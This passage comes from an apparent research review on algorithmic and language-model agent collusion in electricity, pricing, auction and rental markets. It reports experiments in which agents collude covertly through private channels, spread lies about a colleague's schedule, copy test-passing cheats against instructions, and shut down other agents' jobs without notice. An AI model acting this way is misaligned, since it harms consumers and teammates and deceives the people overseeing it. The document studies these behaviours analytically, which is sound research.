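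Few other studies help settle the question. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou knew of only a handful on tacit collusion among learning electricity bidders and named two. Their study appears to be the only one that both compares the same market with and without line limits and tests how bidders respond to a deviation.

### High prices from poor exploration

Bidders may also keep prices high because they have not explored enough to learn that a lower price would earn them more. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated algorithms that traded stored electricity from batteries and learned only from past prices and their own earnings. The algorithms soon behaved as if they were colluding, but the researchers argued that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

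Suppose, for example, that two algorithms without memory can each charge a high or a low price. They earn $10 each if both charge the high price and $4 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $15 and the other earns nothing. Each therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

While both algorithms choose at random, the low price earns $9.50 on average and the high price $5. Both then settle on the low price and earn only $4 each. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on the future, their estimates for the low price fall below $5 after 17 rounds. Because they have received the same payoffs, both switch to the high price at the same time and start to earn $10 each. If exploration has ended, they keep that price permanently. No threat of punishment holds them to it, and either could earn $15 by switching back.

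Continued exploration can correct the mistake, but an algorithm would have to undercut the other about seven times before its estimate for the low price rose above $10. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) shows that algorithms of this kind do not settle on cooperation if they keep exploring at a constant rate indefinitely, but can become trapped if exploration fades too quickly. In simulations with a one-round memory and final exploration rates of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the algorithms cooperated less when they explored more.

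Abada and colleagues also tried actor-critic algorithms, the family that includes TD3. These did not cooperate, and they earned more than the Q-learning algorithms they competed against. A company would therefore have reason to replace software that kept prices high by mistake. The researchers advise checking for poor exploration before investigating whether algorithms are colluding.

*Less than meets the eye* (2024) extends the objection to the forced-deviation test. It argues that algorithms experimenting at the same time and adjusting slowly can produce both high prices and apparent punishments, without either causing the other. For example, an algorithm that encounters an unusually low price may be relying on estimates from early in training, when both sides were still choosing at random. Its response might look like retaliation even if the prospect of it had never kept anyone's price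 high.

### Replies to the objection

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that some apparent collusion is spurious but argue that some is genuine. They compared two ways for an algorithm to explore prices in a market where each unit cost $1 and buyers would pay up to $2. In the first, the algorithm started with an unrealistically high estimate for every price and kept trying prices until the results had lowered its estimates to realistic levels. In the second, it explored at random, as in their original experiment.

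Algorithms that began with inflated estimates settled on high prices even when they had no memory. Those that explored at random and had no memory almost always charged about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. But with memory and enough patience, algorithms that explored at random earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished deviations.

This is strong evidence against the claim that poor exploration explains every case, because the same exploration method produced competitive prices when collusion was impossible and high prices when it was possible. It is weaker evidence against the claim that apparent punishments are a by-product of learning. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' puzzling finding that the algorithms punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Some theoretical punishment strategies do the same, so this finding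 does not rule out genuine collusion, but the same behaviour might also appear if the algorithms reacted badly to any unfamiliar price.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) studies whether collusion persists when companies can choose how much their algorithms explore. It models two Q-learning algorithms in a class of games that includes price competition and auctions. In every equilibrium, both players earned more than they would have by competing in a single round. They tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly, which reduced their combined profit but did not remove the gain. Conjeaud defines collusion by profits, so this result shows that high prices can survive deliberate choices about exploration but leaves open whether punishment sustains them.

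Both explanations can be right in different markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated financial trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In some market conditions, the algorithms earned collusive profits through strategies that responded to price changes, and in others through biased learning that confirmed itself, which the paper calls "artificial stupidity".

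### Poor exploration on the grid

The choice of algorithm does not show whether the bidders on the seven-bus grid learned badly. Actor-critic algorithms did not cooperate in *Collusion by mistake*, but the 2023 reply by Calvano and colleagues cites another study in which these algorithms learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning did. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used one exploration schedule and do not report whether more exploration would have lowered the offers.

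Their medium-demand case gives some reason to suspect poor learning. When the researchers forced G5 to maximise its immediate profit, its rivals did not punish it and it kept the gain. G5's learned offer was therefore a mistake, because it could have earned more all along. Structural market power may explain why prices were above cost, but not why G5 passed up a profit it could have taken without risking retaliation.

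The same problem affects the short-sighted bidders. If they made high offers because of structural market power, none of them should have been able to gain in the current round by changing its offer. If they had explored too little, at least one probably could have. The researchers repeated the forced deviation with these bidders and reported how the rivals' offers changed, but not whether the deviator's profit rose, which would help to separate the two explanations.

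Real bidders would also have much less time to learn. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only over periods too long to matter to a company. In the original pricing experiment, learning took about 850,000 rounds in a typical setting, or 97 years at one round an hour. The 100,000 rounds on the seven-bus grid would take more than 11 years in an hourly market and almost a year in one that cleared every five minutes. Demand, costs and line limits would have to stay the same throughout. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but software that had learned to coordinate with simulated rivals might not recognise the behaviour of real ones.

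## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike the learning bidders, language-model agents can talk to one another and can hold positions that a bidding algorithm never has, such as control of a hospital's supplies. Most experiments with them vary who holds such a position, who can talk to whom, or how many sellers compete, but very few vary how much capacity there is.

### Control of a hospital's supplies

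Nakamura and colleagues built their hospital system from two kinds of agent. Each department agent schedules one service, such as radiology or surgery, at one hospital. A single agent called the resource provisioner holds a central stock of supplies and moves them where they are short. The team earns 1,000 points for each patient who completes treatment, minus the hours the treatment took. It loses 500 points for every step left unscheduled for a patient who has not completed treatment, and 300 points each time a department schedules a step without enough supplies.

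These rules give the provisioner more leverage than any department. If one radiology department is slow, the patient can go to another hospital with room, which adds four hours and a penalty of about four points. The penalty for a missing anesthetic is 300 points, and there is only one provisioner.

The researchers measured results as regret, the gap between an actual score and the best one available. Overall regret is this gap for the team's joint score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Coalition regret is how much more each member could have earned by changing only its own action, averaged over the members, so a low value means the coalition did well for itself.

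They then told some agents to conspire and gave them a private channel. Some coalitions included the provisioner, and others consisted only of departments from one hospital. The table gives the overall regret, with ranges across the models tested.

| Secret instruction | Coalition with the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Favour your own members without visibly hurting the team | 0.04–0.09 | About the same as with no coalition |
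| Favour your own members at the team's expense | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the team, even at your own expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 (GPT models), 0.07 (Kimi K2) |

Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably. When the instruction was to stay covert, the coalition's own regret was 0.02–0.08 with the provisioner and 0.20–0.32 with departments alone. Including the provisioner increased the harm to the team only when the coalition aimed to cause harm, and even then the ranges for the GPT models overlapped. When the aim was to favour their own members, coalitions with the provisioner left the team about as well off as usual, while coalitions of departments alone tended to harm it more.

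The evidence is thin because each condition was tested on only five randomly generated versions of the problem (five random seeds). The researchers also refined the secret instructions over several rounds and adapted some of them to the role, so better advice may explain part of the provisioner's success. The scoring may explain another part. None of the listed rewards and penalties appears to depend directly on the provisioner's own stock or shipments, so its individual regret may be close to zero whatever it does. That would halve the average regret of a two-member coalition, which is too little to account for the whole difference.

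Above all, the researchers supplied the aims, so the results do not show how often a provisioner would join a coalition unprompted.

Agents can also fail to use an advantage. In a second setting, six agents on a software team choose tickets to work on, and two of them have instructions to collude. The researchers let two Kimi K2 colluders choose first, but this did not significantly improve their results. The colluders did not take the better tickets that were available.

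### When every vote is indispensable

Whether an agent is pivotal can depend on the voting rule. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three agents represent three groups. One agent puts a plan to a vote, and if the vote fails, each group receives a fallback payoff. Every voter is pivotal under unanimity, while under majority rule no single voter is pivotal but any two are jointly pivotal.

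GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, and each game led to two votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two plans passed, and both benefited everyone, so the veto protected the minority. Every game offered one plan that would have helped all three groups, but under unanimity the groups usually missed it because the proposers put it to a vote only those two times.

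Pairs therefore often exploited the third agent when agents were jointly pivotal, but never did when each was pivotal alone. This fits the theory but is weak evidence of coordination. Each agent voted separately after seeing its own payoff, so two agents could outvote the third without having agreed to.

The agent that controls the agenda is also pivotal, and it often used that power badly. In one later game, played by a Qwen model under a unanimity rule, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second agent voted no, and everyone received the fallback. Another plan would have given the proposer 57 points and left every group better off than the fallback did.

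Across 60 such games, proposers reached an agreement that benefited all three groups only six times. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would help, the number rose to 31. These agents held a strong position but misjudged what it allowed them to do, like the human traders who did not price according to their place in a large network.

### Private channels and network shapes

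A constrained channel gives someone leverage because it carries too little. Most experiments on channels instead give some agents an extra channel, so they provide evidence about whether communication helps agents collude, but only indirect evidence about bottlenecks.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by opening a private channel between two randomly chosen agents that had no secret instructions. The prompt described the channel neutrally. In the comparison runs, the whole team used one public channel. A language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating was 0.51 higher with the private channel (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71).

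The pair's actions changed much less. Coalition advantage, the other agents' average regret minus the pair's, rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. It rose in 11 of the 19 models, and in 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. They repeated the neutral test with 50 seeds for GPT-4.1-mini, chosen because its increase had looked large, and found an increase of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30).

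Even the higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private message from the neutral test, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplicates, which helps the whole team. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of that extra opportunity from the effect of secrecy.

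Their comparison of network shapes comes closer to a real bottleneck. In a star network, one agent is in the middle and the others can talk only to it, while in a complete network all agents can talk to each other. The table shows the average regret of colluding agents on the software team, where a lower figure means they did better for themselves.

| Model | Star | Complete | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|
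| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Colluders did worst in the star with all three models, perhaps because they knew less about which tickets the others wanted. The results varied widely between runs, from 0 to 20 for GPT-4o-mini in the star, so the ranking is tentative. A test of leverage would also have to place a colluder in the middle in some runs and at the edge in others, because only the agent in the middle controls what the rest can hear.

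The spread of lies also depends on the network. In a meeting-scheduling task, dishonest agents claimed that a colleague was away all week. When they all lied about the same colleague, belief in the lie grew roughly in line with the number of dishonest agents in most networks, though the schedule suffered less. When each lied about a different colleague, belief in the lies often stayed low in the star and complete networks, where no agent is more than two steps from anyone who could contradict the claim. A central agent can therefore help honest agents check claims, as well as help dishonest agents spread false ones.

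### Messages between sellers

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model agents, five sellers and five buyers, trade metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. The sellers could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten.

With messages, the sellers' written reasoning contained more signs of coordination, and their asking prices were higher and became more alike over time. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the 95 per cent intervals overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at about $451 compared with $613, but these intervals overlap too. The averages imply roughly 40 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers who held out for a high price seem to have lost many sales.

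Pressure from the chief executive affected price more than the sellers' messages did. When sellers received a note from the executive threatening to decommission those that did not maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. On its own, a warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages reduced the average price to $86.24, but it had almost no effect when sellers also received the executive's note.

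Capacity in this market was limited because each agent could trade only one lot a round. The five buyers needed all five sellers, so the residual supply index without any one seller was 0.8 and every seller was pivotal. The sellers also needed all five buyers to sell their five lots. Any price between $80 and $100 would have balanced supply and demand. The researchers used the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, so an average price 52 cents higher is poor evidence of collusion. The sellers' asking prices and written reasoning are better evidence, but all of these sellers were pivotal, and the experiment had no comparison group of sellers that buyers could do without.

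### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Agents can also influence one another without proposing a deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated.

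Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after agents could see their neighbours' code to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

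That comparison alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours, since agents may cheat more on some problems whatever their neighbours do. Smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what agents saw provide better evidence. Showing agents one cheat that the check had accepted raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in the networks. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

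None of this required a coalition or a bottleneck. The agents shared no aim beyond passing the test, and each could see the same number of neighbours. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The automated check was closer to a pivotal role, because all the work had to pass through it. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied a cheat that the check had marked as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share fell to 68 per cent. A faulty checker can therefore spread a bad practice through a team even if it belongs to no coalition and gains nothing. Replacing it with a competent one helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

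### Markets with few sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers in their pricing experiment from two to five and ran each market ten times. They instructed all the sellers to be patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. They treated prices as converged once the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row.

| Sellers | Average rounds to converge | Average price | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Rise above it |
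|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Did not converge in 1,000 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's demand formula. The researchers compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which puts prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above that benchmark for three, four and five sellers. But each new competitor lowers the competitive price, so the fixed benchmark makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. The five sellers failed to settle on a common price, but even the lowest price in the final round was on average 15 per cent above the competitive level for five sellers, so their profits stayed above normal.

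Three sellers also did better than two. Their average price of $2.00 is what a monopolist that owned all three products would charge. Convergence was faster with fewer sellers, as theory would suggest, but the price did not fall steadily as sellers were added.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that uncertainty kept the five sellers from converging. The agents wrote more defensively as the market grew, often mentioning price wars and undercutting. Impatience probably doesn't explain the failure, since five sellers need a discount factor of only 0.8 to collude in the simplest model. The convergence test is also harder to pass with more sellers, because a single stray price breaks the run.

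Some differences between two sellers also reduced prices. Unequal patience roughly halved the price rise, and hiding the rival's past prices from one agent lowered it from 22 to 7 per cent. A seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot easily notice or punish undercutting. But pairing a large model with a smaller version left the rise at 21 per cent, because the small model learned to follow the large one.

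The protection was weaker with a more capable model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92, so they were giving up profit as well as overcharging. Unequal patience reduced the price to $2.00 and unequal data reduced it to $2.09, both more than a third above the competitive level.

How a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the number of competitors. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents that chose a price each round after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

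Both studies had few sellers, but capacity was not scarce. Each seller could serve every customer its price attracted, so no seller was pivotal. The results are evidence about whether a small number of rivals can coordinate, but not about what happens when buyers cannot do without them.

In the extreme case, one seller and one buyer can trade only with each other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations of this kind with nine models. When both sides used the same provider's models, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40 per cent with OpenAI's, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. The split depended most on how patient the prompt told each agent to be. A structural screen would give the same result for all these negotiations, because it measures how much each side needs the other, not how well each agent bargains.

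### A gatekeeper between sellers and shoppers

An online shopping platform is a gatekeeper because it decides which products a shopper sees first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated one platform, six sellers and an AI shopping agent. The platform learned how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranked products. The sellers learned how much to pay and how far to embellish their descriptions. The shopping agent favoured products near the top of the list, as real language models do.

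The measure of harm was consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Affonso compared it with a market in which the platform ranked by quality and sellers did not embellish:

- When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0 per cent.
- When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 per cent, because good sellers earned more and could spend more on their descriptions.
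- When both learned, it fell by 37.1 per cent.

If the two effects had just added up, the fall would have been 17.4 per cent, but the actual fall was more than double that. The platform decided which products went in the positions the shopper favoured, and embellishment worked best in those positions.

A further test fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9 per cent when payments had no more than two-thirds of the weight in the ranking, but reduced it by 69 per cent when payments alone decided the ranking. The harm from the sellers' learning therefore depended on the weight given to payments, which only the platform could set.

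The platform and sellers each earned more by exploiting the shopper, whatever the other did, so the bottleneck made coordination unnecessary. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", but the term fits poorly because rivals that tacitly collude hold back for fear of retaliation, which the platform and sellers did not do.

The result also comes from a simplified market. The platform and sellers used Q-learning, and the shopper was a formula calibrated to the measured biases of language models. A live shopping agent might notice poor purchases or compare platforms. In every run, all the shopping went through one platform, so the simulation shows what a gatekeeper's choices can do but not how much a second platform would help.

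### The comparison that is still missing

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou could run the same learning bidders with and without line limits. No experiment has yet made the equivalent comparison for language-model agents, with the same agents doing the same work under the same instructions, with and without a capacity bottleneck. The hospital study changed who belonged to the coalition, and the bargaining study changed the voting rule. The other experiments changed who could communicate, how many sellers there were or what the agents could see.

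Two further studies do put language-model agents under scarcity. In one setting of *Worse Together* (2026), 4 to 16 agents share an overnight budget for AI use that is too small for all their jobs. The researchers counted takeovers, in which one agent shuts down another's job without agreement or notice. The results are consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped, except in the largest teams. Scarcity can therefore lead to neglect and conflict as well as coalitions. However, because the budget in this setting is always too small, the results do not show how the same agents would behave with a large enough budget.

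*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a setting in which a coalition could take full control of a bottleneck. Three agents, A, B and C, queue for scarce computing time. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue and may move one other agent to the front. Suppose A finishes first and moves C ahead of B. When C finishes, it moves A ahead of B. The two can repeat this indefinitely, so B never gets a turn. Neither A nor C could do this alone. To learn whether scarcity prompts such a deal, a researcher would have to rerun the same three agents with enough computing time for everyone.

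The double auction would need only a small change, to the number of buyers. If five sellers can each sell one lot a round, the number of buyers determines how indispensable the sellers are. With five buyers, every seller is pivotal, because a buyer goes without a lot if any one seller doesn't sell. With four buyers, it takes two sellers to leave a buyer without a lot, and with three buyers, it takes three. The researcher could run each version with and without messages, count how often sellers propose a deal, and force one seller to undercut to see whether the others retaliate. If coordination is most common at moderate scarcity, proposals and retaliation should be more frequent with three or four buyers than with five, even if prices are highest with five.

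## Deployed systems: shared software and shared channels

Most agents in the experiments needed some way to coordinate, such as messages, threats or imitation. Outside the laboratory, competing companies often buy pricing or bidding software from the same provider, and one program that serves several rivals could coordinate them without any of these. A common controller is any owner, software provider or base model that steers several nominally separate agents.

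In the town that needs 40 MW from three 25 MW stations, A and B are jointly pivotal, but each has a reason to undercut the other's offer at the $1,000 cap. Suppose one program bids for both stations and maximises their combined profit. It can offer all 50 MW at $1,000, sell the 15 MW that C cannot supply and make a profit of $14,250 an hour. It gains nothing by undercutting itself, so it can keep the price at the cap without threats or patience. A and B now behave like one pivotal supplier, although they still have separate owners.

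If the program instead maximises each station's profit separately, A and B are still rivals, even though they use the same tool. We therefore can't tell whether they coordinate from the shared provider alone.

A shared base model is usually a weaker form of control. Two companies can give the same language model different instructions and private data. Sharing the model doesn't make either company's agent value the other company's profit, though the two agents may react similarly to the same news.

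### Bidding software for Australian batteries

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a shared controller in a working market. It covers large batteries on Australia's main electricity market from April 2025 to February 2026. The batteries mostly charge during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and discharge in the evening. The market sets a price in each region every five minutes. Each battery offers its power in up to ten price bands. Its owner fixes the band prices the day before, but can move quantities between bands until the market clears.

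A day has 288 of these intervals, so owners generally leave the bidding to software called an autobidder. The owner sets broad limits, such as how much risk to take, and the software forecasts prices, then calculates and submits the bids. Eschenbaum argues that the calculations are so complex that owners rarely override the software, but has no direct data on this.

There was no ready-made list of which battery used which software, so Eschenbaum compiled one by hand from company filings, public statements and known combinations of hardware and software. The list links 42 of the 52 batteries to 11 providers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run about two-thirds of the listed capacity. Fluence's share is 63 per cent in New South Wales, and Tesla's is 59 per cent in Queensland and 57 per cent in Victoria.

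### Similar bids without coordination

In July 2025, the grid operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries were holding. Eschenbaum measured how strongly the timing of bid changes was correlated between pairs of batteries, both before and after this reform. A correlation of 1 would mean that two batteries always changed their bids at the same time.

| Pair of batteries | Correlation before the reform | After |
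|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Batteries on the same software clearly changed their bids at similar times, and more so after the reform. For pairs with the same software and region, the correlation in bid levels stayed at 0.37. It fell for other pairs, so the bid levels of same-software, same-region pairs became more alike only relative to the others.

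None of this requires coordination. If the software forecasts a shortage at 8 p.m., it will advise every customer to save energy for then, and each customer benefits from that advice separately. The reform also seems to have helped battery owners pursue their own interests. In a random check of altered energy bids, 21.7 per cent of cases before the reform included a change that would have earned the owner more than $1 extra (all battery figures are in Australian dollars), compared with 8.8 per cent afterwards.

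Shared software can harm customers even when it serves each owner faithfully. Errors and differences in forecasts partly cancel out when there are many providers, but if there is only one, all the batteries respond to the same forecast and prices swing further. Suppose customers use 100 MW in a quiet hour and 200 MW in a tight one. With many providers, the price is $90 per MWh in the quiet hour and $110 in the tight one. With one provider, it is $80 and $120. The average of the two prices is $100 either way, but the total bill rises from $31,000 to $32,000 because customers use more in the hour when the price is higher. These numbers are invented, but Eschenbaum derives the same effect from a simplified model.

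### Re-clearing the market with different bids

To test for more than a shared forecast, Eschenbaum checked whether batteries earned less than they could have when earning more would have hurt rivals on the same software.

Suppose two batteries with different owners, North and South, use the same software. North is selling 20 MW at $100 and holding back another 10 MW that is expected to sell for $60 later. If it offered the extra power now, the price would fall to $98. North would make $380 an hour on the extra 10 MW and lose $40 on the 20 MW it was already selling, for a net gain of $340. South, which is selling 200 MW, would lose $400. Software that maximised only North's profit would sell the extra power, but software that maximised the two batteries' combined profit would hold it back, because together they would lose $60.

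The test puts a number on this restraint, the weight λ that a battery's bids appear to place on the profits of other owners' batteries on the same software. If the software is doing its job, no change to a bid should satisfy

own gain + λ × effect on the other owners' profits > 0

At λ = 0, each battery serves only its owner, and at λ = 1, the software treats all its customers as one company. North's restraint makes sense only if λ is at least 340/400, or 0.85.

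The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate what stored energy is worth to each battery if it waits. The estimate depends on the time of day, the charge left in the battery and recent prices.
2. Take some of the capacity that a battery had priced just above the market price, move it down to the price band in which the market cleared, and run the market again. For this, Eschenbaum used an open-source copy of the operator's clearing software, which reproduced actual prices with a median error of 5 cents per megawatt-hour.
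3. For each value of λ from 0 to 1, add up the squares of the gains that the batteries still appear to have missed. The estimate is the value that leaves the smallest total.

The final sample has about 49,500 altered bids from 19 batteries, 12 on Tesla's software and 7 on Fluence's. All come from the hours between 4 and 10 p.m., when batteries most often set the price.

The test resembles the residual demand analysis of Alberta's market, but here the suspected group is known in advance from its shared software provider, so the researcher can check whose profits a battery protected by holding back.

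### Restraint above a 30 per cent share

The estimated weight on rivals' profits was close to one for both products when the provider's share of near-margin capacity (battery capacity offered within one price band of the market price) was between roughly 30 and 70 per cent. In that range, counting rivals' profits improved the fit, and the results ruled out a weight of zero. Below about 30 per cent, it hardly improved the fit. Above 70 per cent, there were too few cases to test because a single owner usually held most of the provider's capacity.

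In the cases behind this result, an average of 2.2 separate owners owned the near-margin capacity that ran on the provider's software. When a battery held back, 83 per cent of the benefit to other batteries on the same software went to those with a different owner. A concentration index based on ownership would count those owners as independent competitors. In Queensland and Victoria, concentration among batteries was more than twice as high when measured by software provider as when measured by owner.

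The estimated weight of λ = 1 is less exact than it sounds, because the method caps λ at one and the fit kept improving up to that limit. Judging by Eschenbaum's chart, counting rivals' profits removed at most about 30 per cent of the unexplained total. Most of the apparently missed profit therefore has some other cause, such as cautious settings or errors in the estimated value of stored energy.

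The software could have the same aim below and above the 30 per cent threshold. If South were selling only 100 MW, it would lose $200 when North sold more, and software that valued both batteries equally would let North sell. The same program can therefore look selfish when its other customers sell little and cooperative when they sell a lot. Eschenbaum addresses a separate worry, that the test was too weak at low shares, by noting that the sample there was large enough to detect an effect of the size found above 30 per cent.

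It is also not a threshold for being pivotal, because the share leaves out the gas and hydro stations that compete with the batteries. A provider could run half of the near-margin batteries in a region and still not be pivotal, if the region had ample power without any of them. The batteries do move the price, though. The most profitable change to a single battery's bid lowered the regional price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour at the median and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases.

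### Checks on other explanations

Owners might have private reasons to hold back, such as a contract or wear on the battery. Eschenbaum calculated the hidden cost per megawatt-hour needed to explain the bids as well as the weight on rivals' profits does. For Tesla's software, no cost was large enough in two of the four ranges of provider share, and the required cost was $16 and $59 in the other two. For Fluence's, it was between $8 and $28. Eschenbaum compared these costs with a benchmark of $11, the most that the estimated value of stored energy moved when the technical settings of the calculation changed. The paper concludes that the hidden cost exceeds this benchmark in every range, but Fluence's $8 is below it. The benchmark also measures uncertainty in the calculation rather than owners' private costs, which could be larger.

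Forecast error probably does not explain the apparent restraint. It could create the same pattern, because the test uses the actual price and a bidder has only a forecast, but the pattern should then be strongest in bids that the software submitted long in advance. The apparent restraint was instead concentrated in changes from the last 15 minutes before the market cleared, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared in bids more than an hour old.

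A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, whatever software it uses, so the third check tests whether the result is only a side effect of falling prices. For each altered bid, Eschenbaum assembled placebo groups of nearby batteries with different owners and software, matched to the real group by number and capacity. If falling prices explained the result, counting the placebo groups' profits should have explained the bids equally well. None of 500 matched placebos improved the fit as much as the real group did.

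This is the best evidence that software matters, but the placebo groups match the real group in installed capacity, not in how much power they were selling at the time. Batteries on the same software tend to act together. If a shared forecasting error made North hold back too much on the same evenings that South was selling heavily, North would appear to be protecting South when the error was the real cause. The timing check only partly rules this out, because a forecast for the next five minutes can be accurate while the forecast for later that evening is wrong.

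The method finds joint profit maximisation where it should exist. When Eschenbaum applied it to batteries with the same owner, the estimated weight was again about one.

### A cost of $5.5 million a year

Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, $3.1 million from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's. He calculates this by taking how much each battery's restraint raised the price in an interval and multiplying it by the region's demand in that interval.

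The calculation changes one battery's bid at a time and holds all other bids fixed. Eschenbaum considers the result conservative, because full coordination would involve several batteries and because the number of batteries is growing quickly. But the result could also be too high. A battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less to sell at 8 p.m., which may raise the 8 p.m. price, and the calculation does not appear to subtract that increase.

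The study also provides little evidence about severe scarcity because it leaves out six days with long runs of prices above $1,000, when a provider's batteries might have been pivotal. It does not compare the same batteries with and without a bottleneck, so it cannot show whether scarcity made the software more cooperative. It also cannot show why the restraint occurred, since it infers the software's aim from bids rather than code. The provider list does not track changes of software, and some of its entries are only probable.

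These autobidders are optimising software, not language models. If a company ran one language-model agent for several competing clients, the agent could similarly favour them as a group, but whether it would depends on its instructions and training.

### Apartment rents and petrol

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found a similar pattern in American apartment buildings. They combined data on which management companies had adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used the software adjusted faster to the market, with lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. Ordinary good management could explain this faster adjustment. The researchers also compared models of landlord behaviour, and the data favoured one in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit. They estimate that this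 raised the average markup by $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year.

The two studies have different weaknesses. The rental data show when companies adopted the software, but the researchers had to estimate how tenants would respond to other rents. The battery data include every bid and the rules that turn bids into prices, but most batteries already used autobidders, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Both studies point to joint profit maximisation, which makes the finding more credible than it would be from either study alone.

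Whether the rental result reflects collusion is still in dispute. Pooling information can change the rents landlords charge even if each pursues only its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from that of collusion.

Limited capacity may explain why the increase was only $25. A nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, according to a PYMNTS column based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. If a building has 100 apartments, 97 of them occupied, and a rival's increase drives away ten tenants, the building can take only three. The rival therefore risks less by raising rents alone and has less to gain from an agreement, as the theory of capacity limits predicts.

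The rental market also had one dominant software provider. RealPage sold two of the main products after buying one from a competitor in 2017. It has more than 80 per cent of the market for this software, according to a February 2026 presentation by Calder-Wang and Kim. That is a share of software sales, not of apartments, so it does not show that RealPage's customers were jointly pivotal in any city.

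In an earlier case, according to Eschenbaum, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) showed that margins rose when competing German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. This is evidence about the effect of adopting an algorithm, not specifically about several stations sharing one.

### The American cases against rental software

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for one of these managers, Willow Bridge, sets out a two-part theory of harm. Landlords allegedly gave RealPage confidential data on leases, renewals and occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to their competitors. By adopting the software, the landlords also allegedly agreed to align their pricing.

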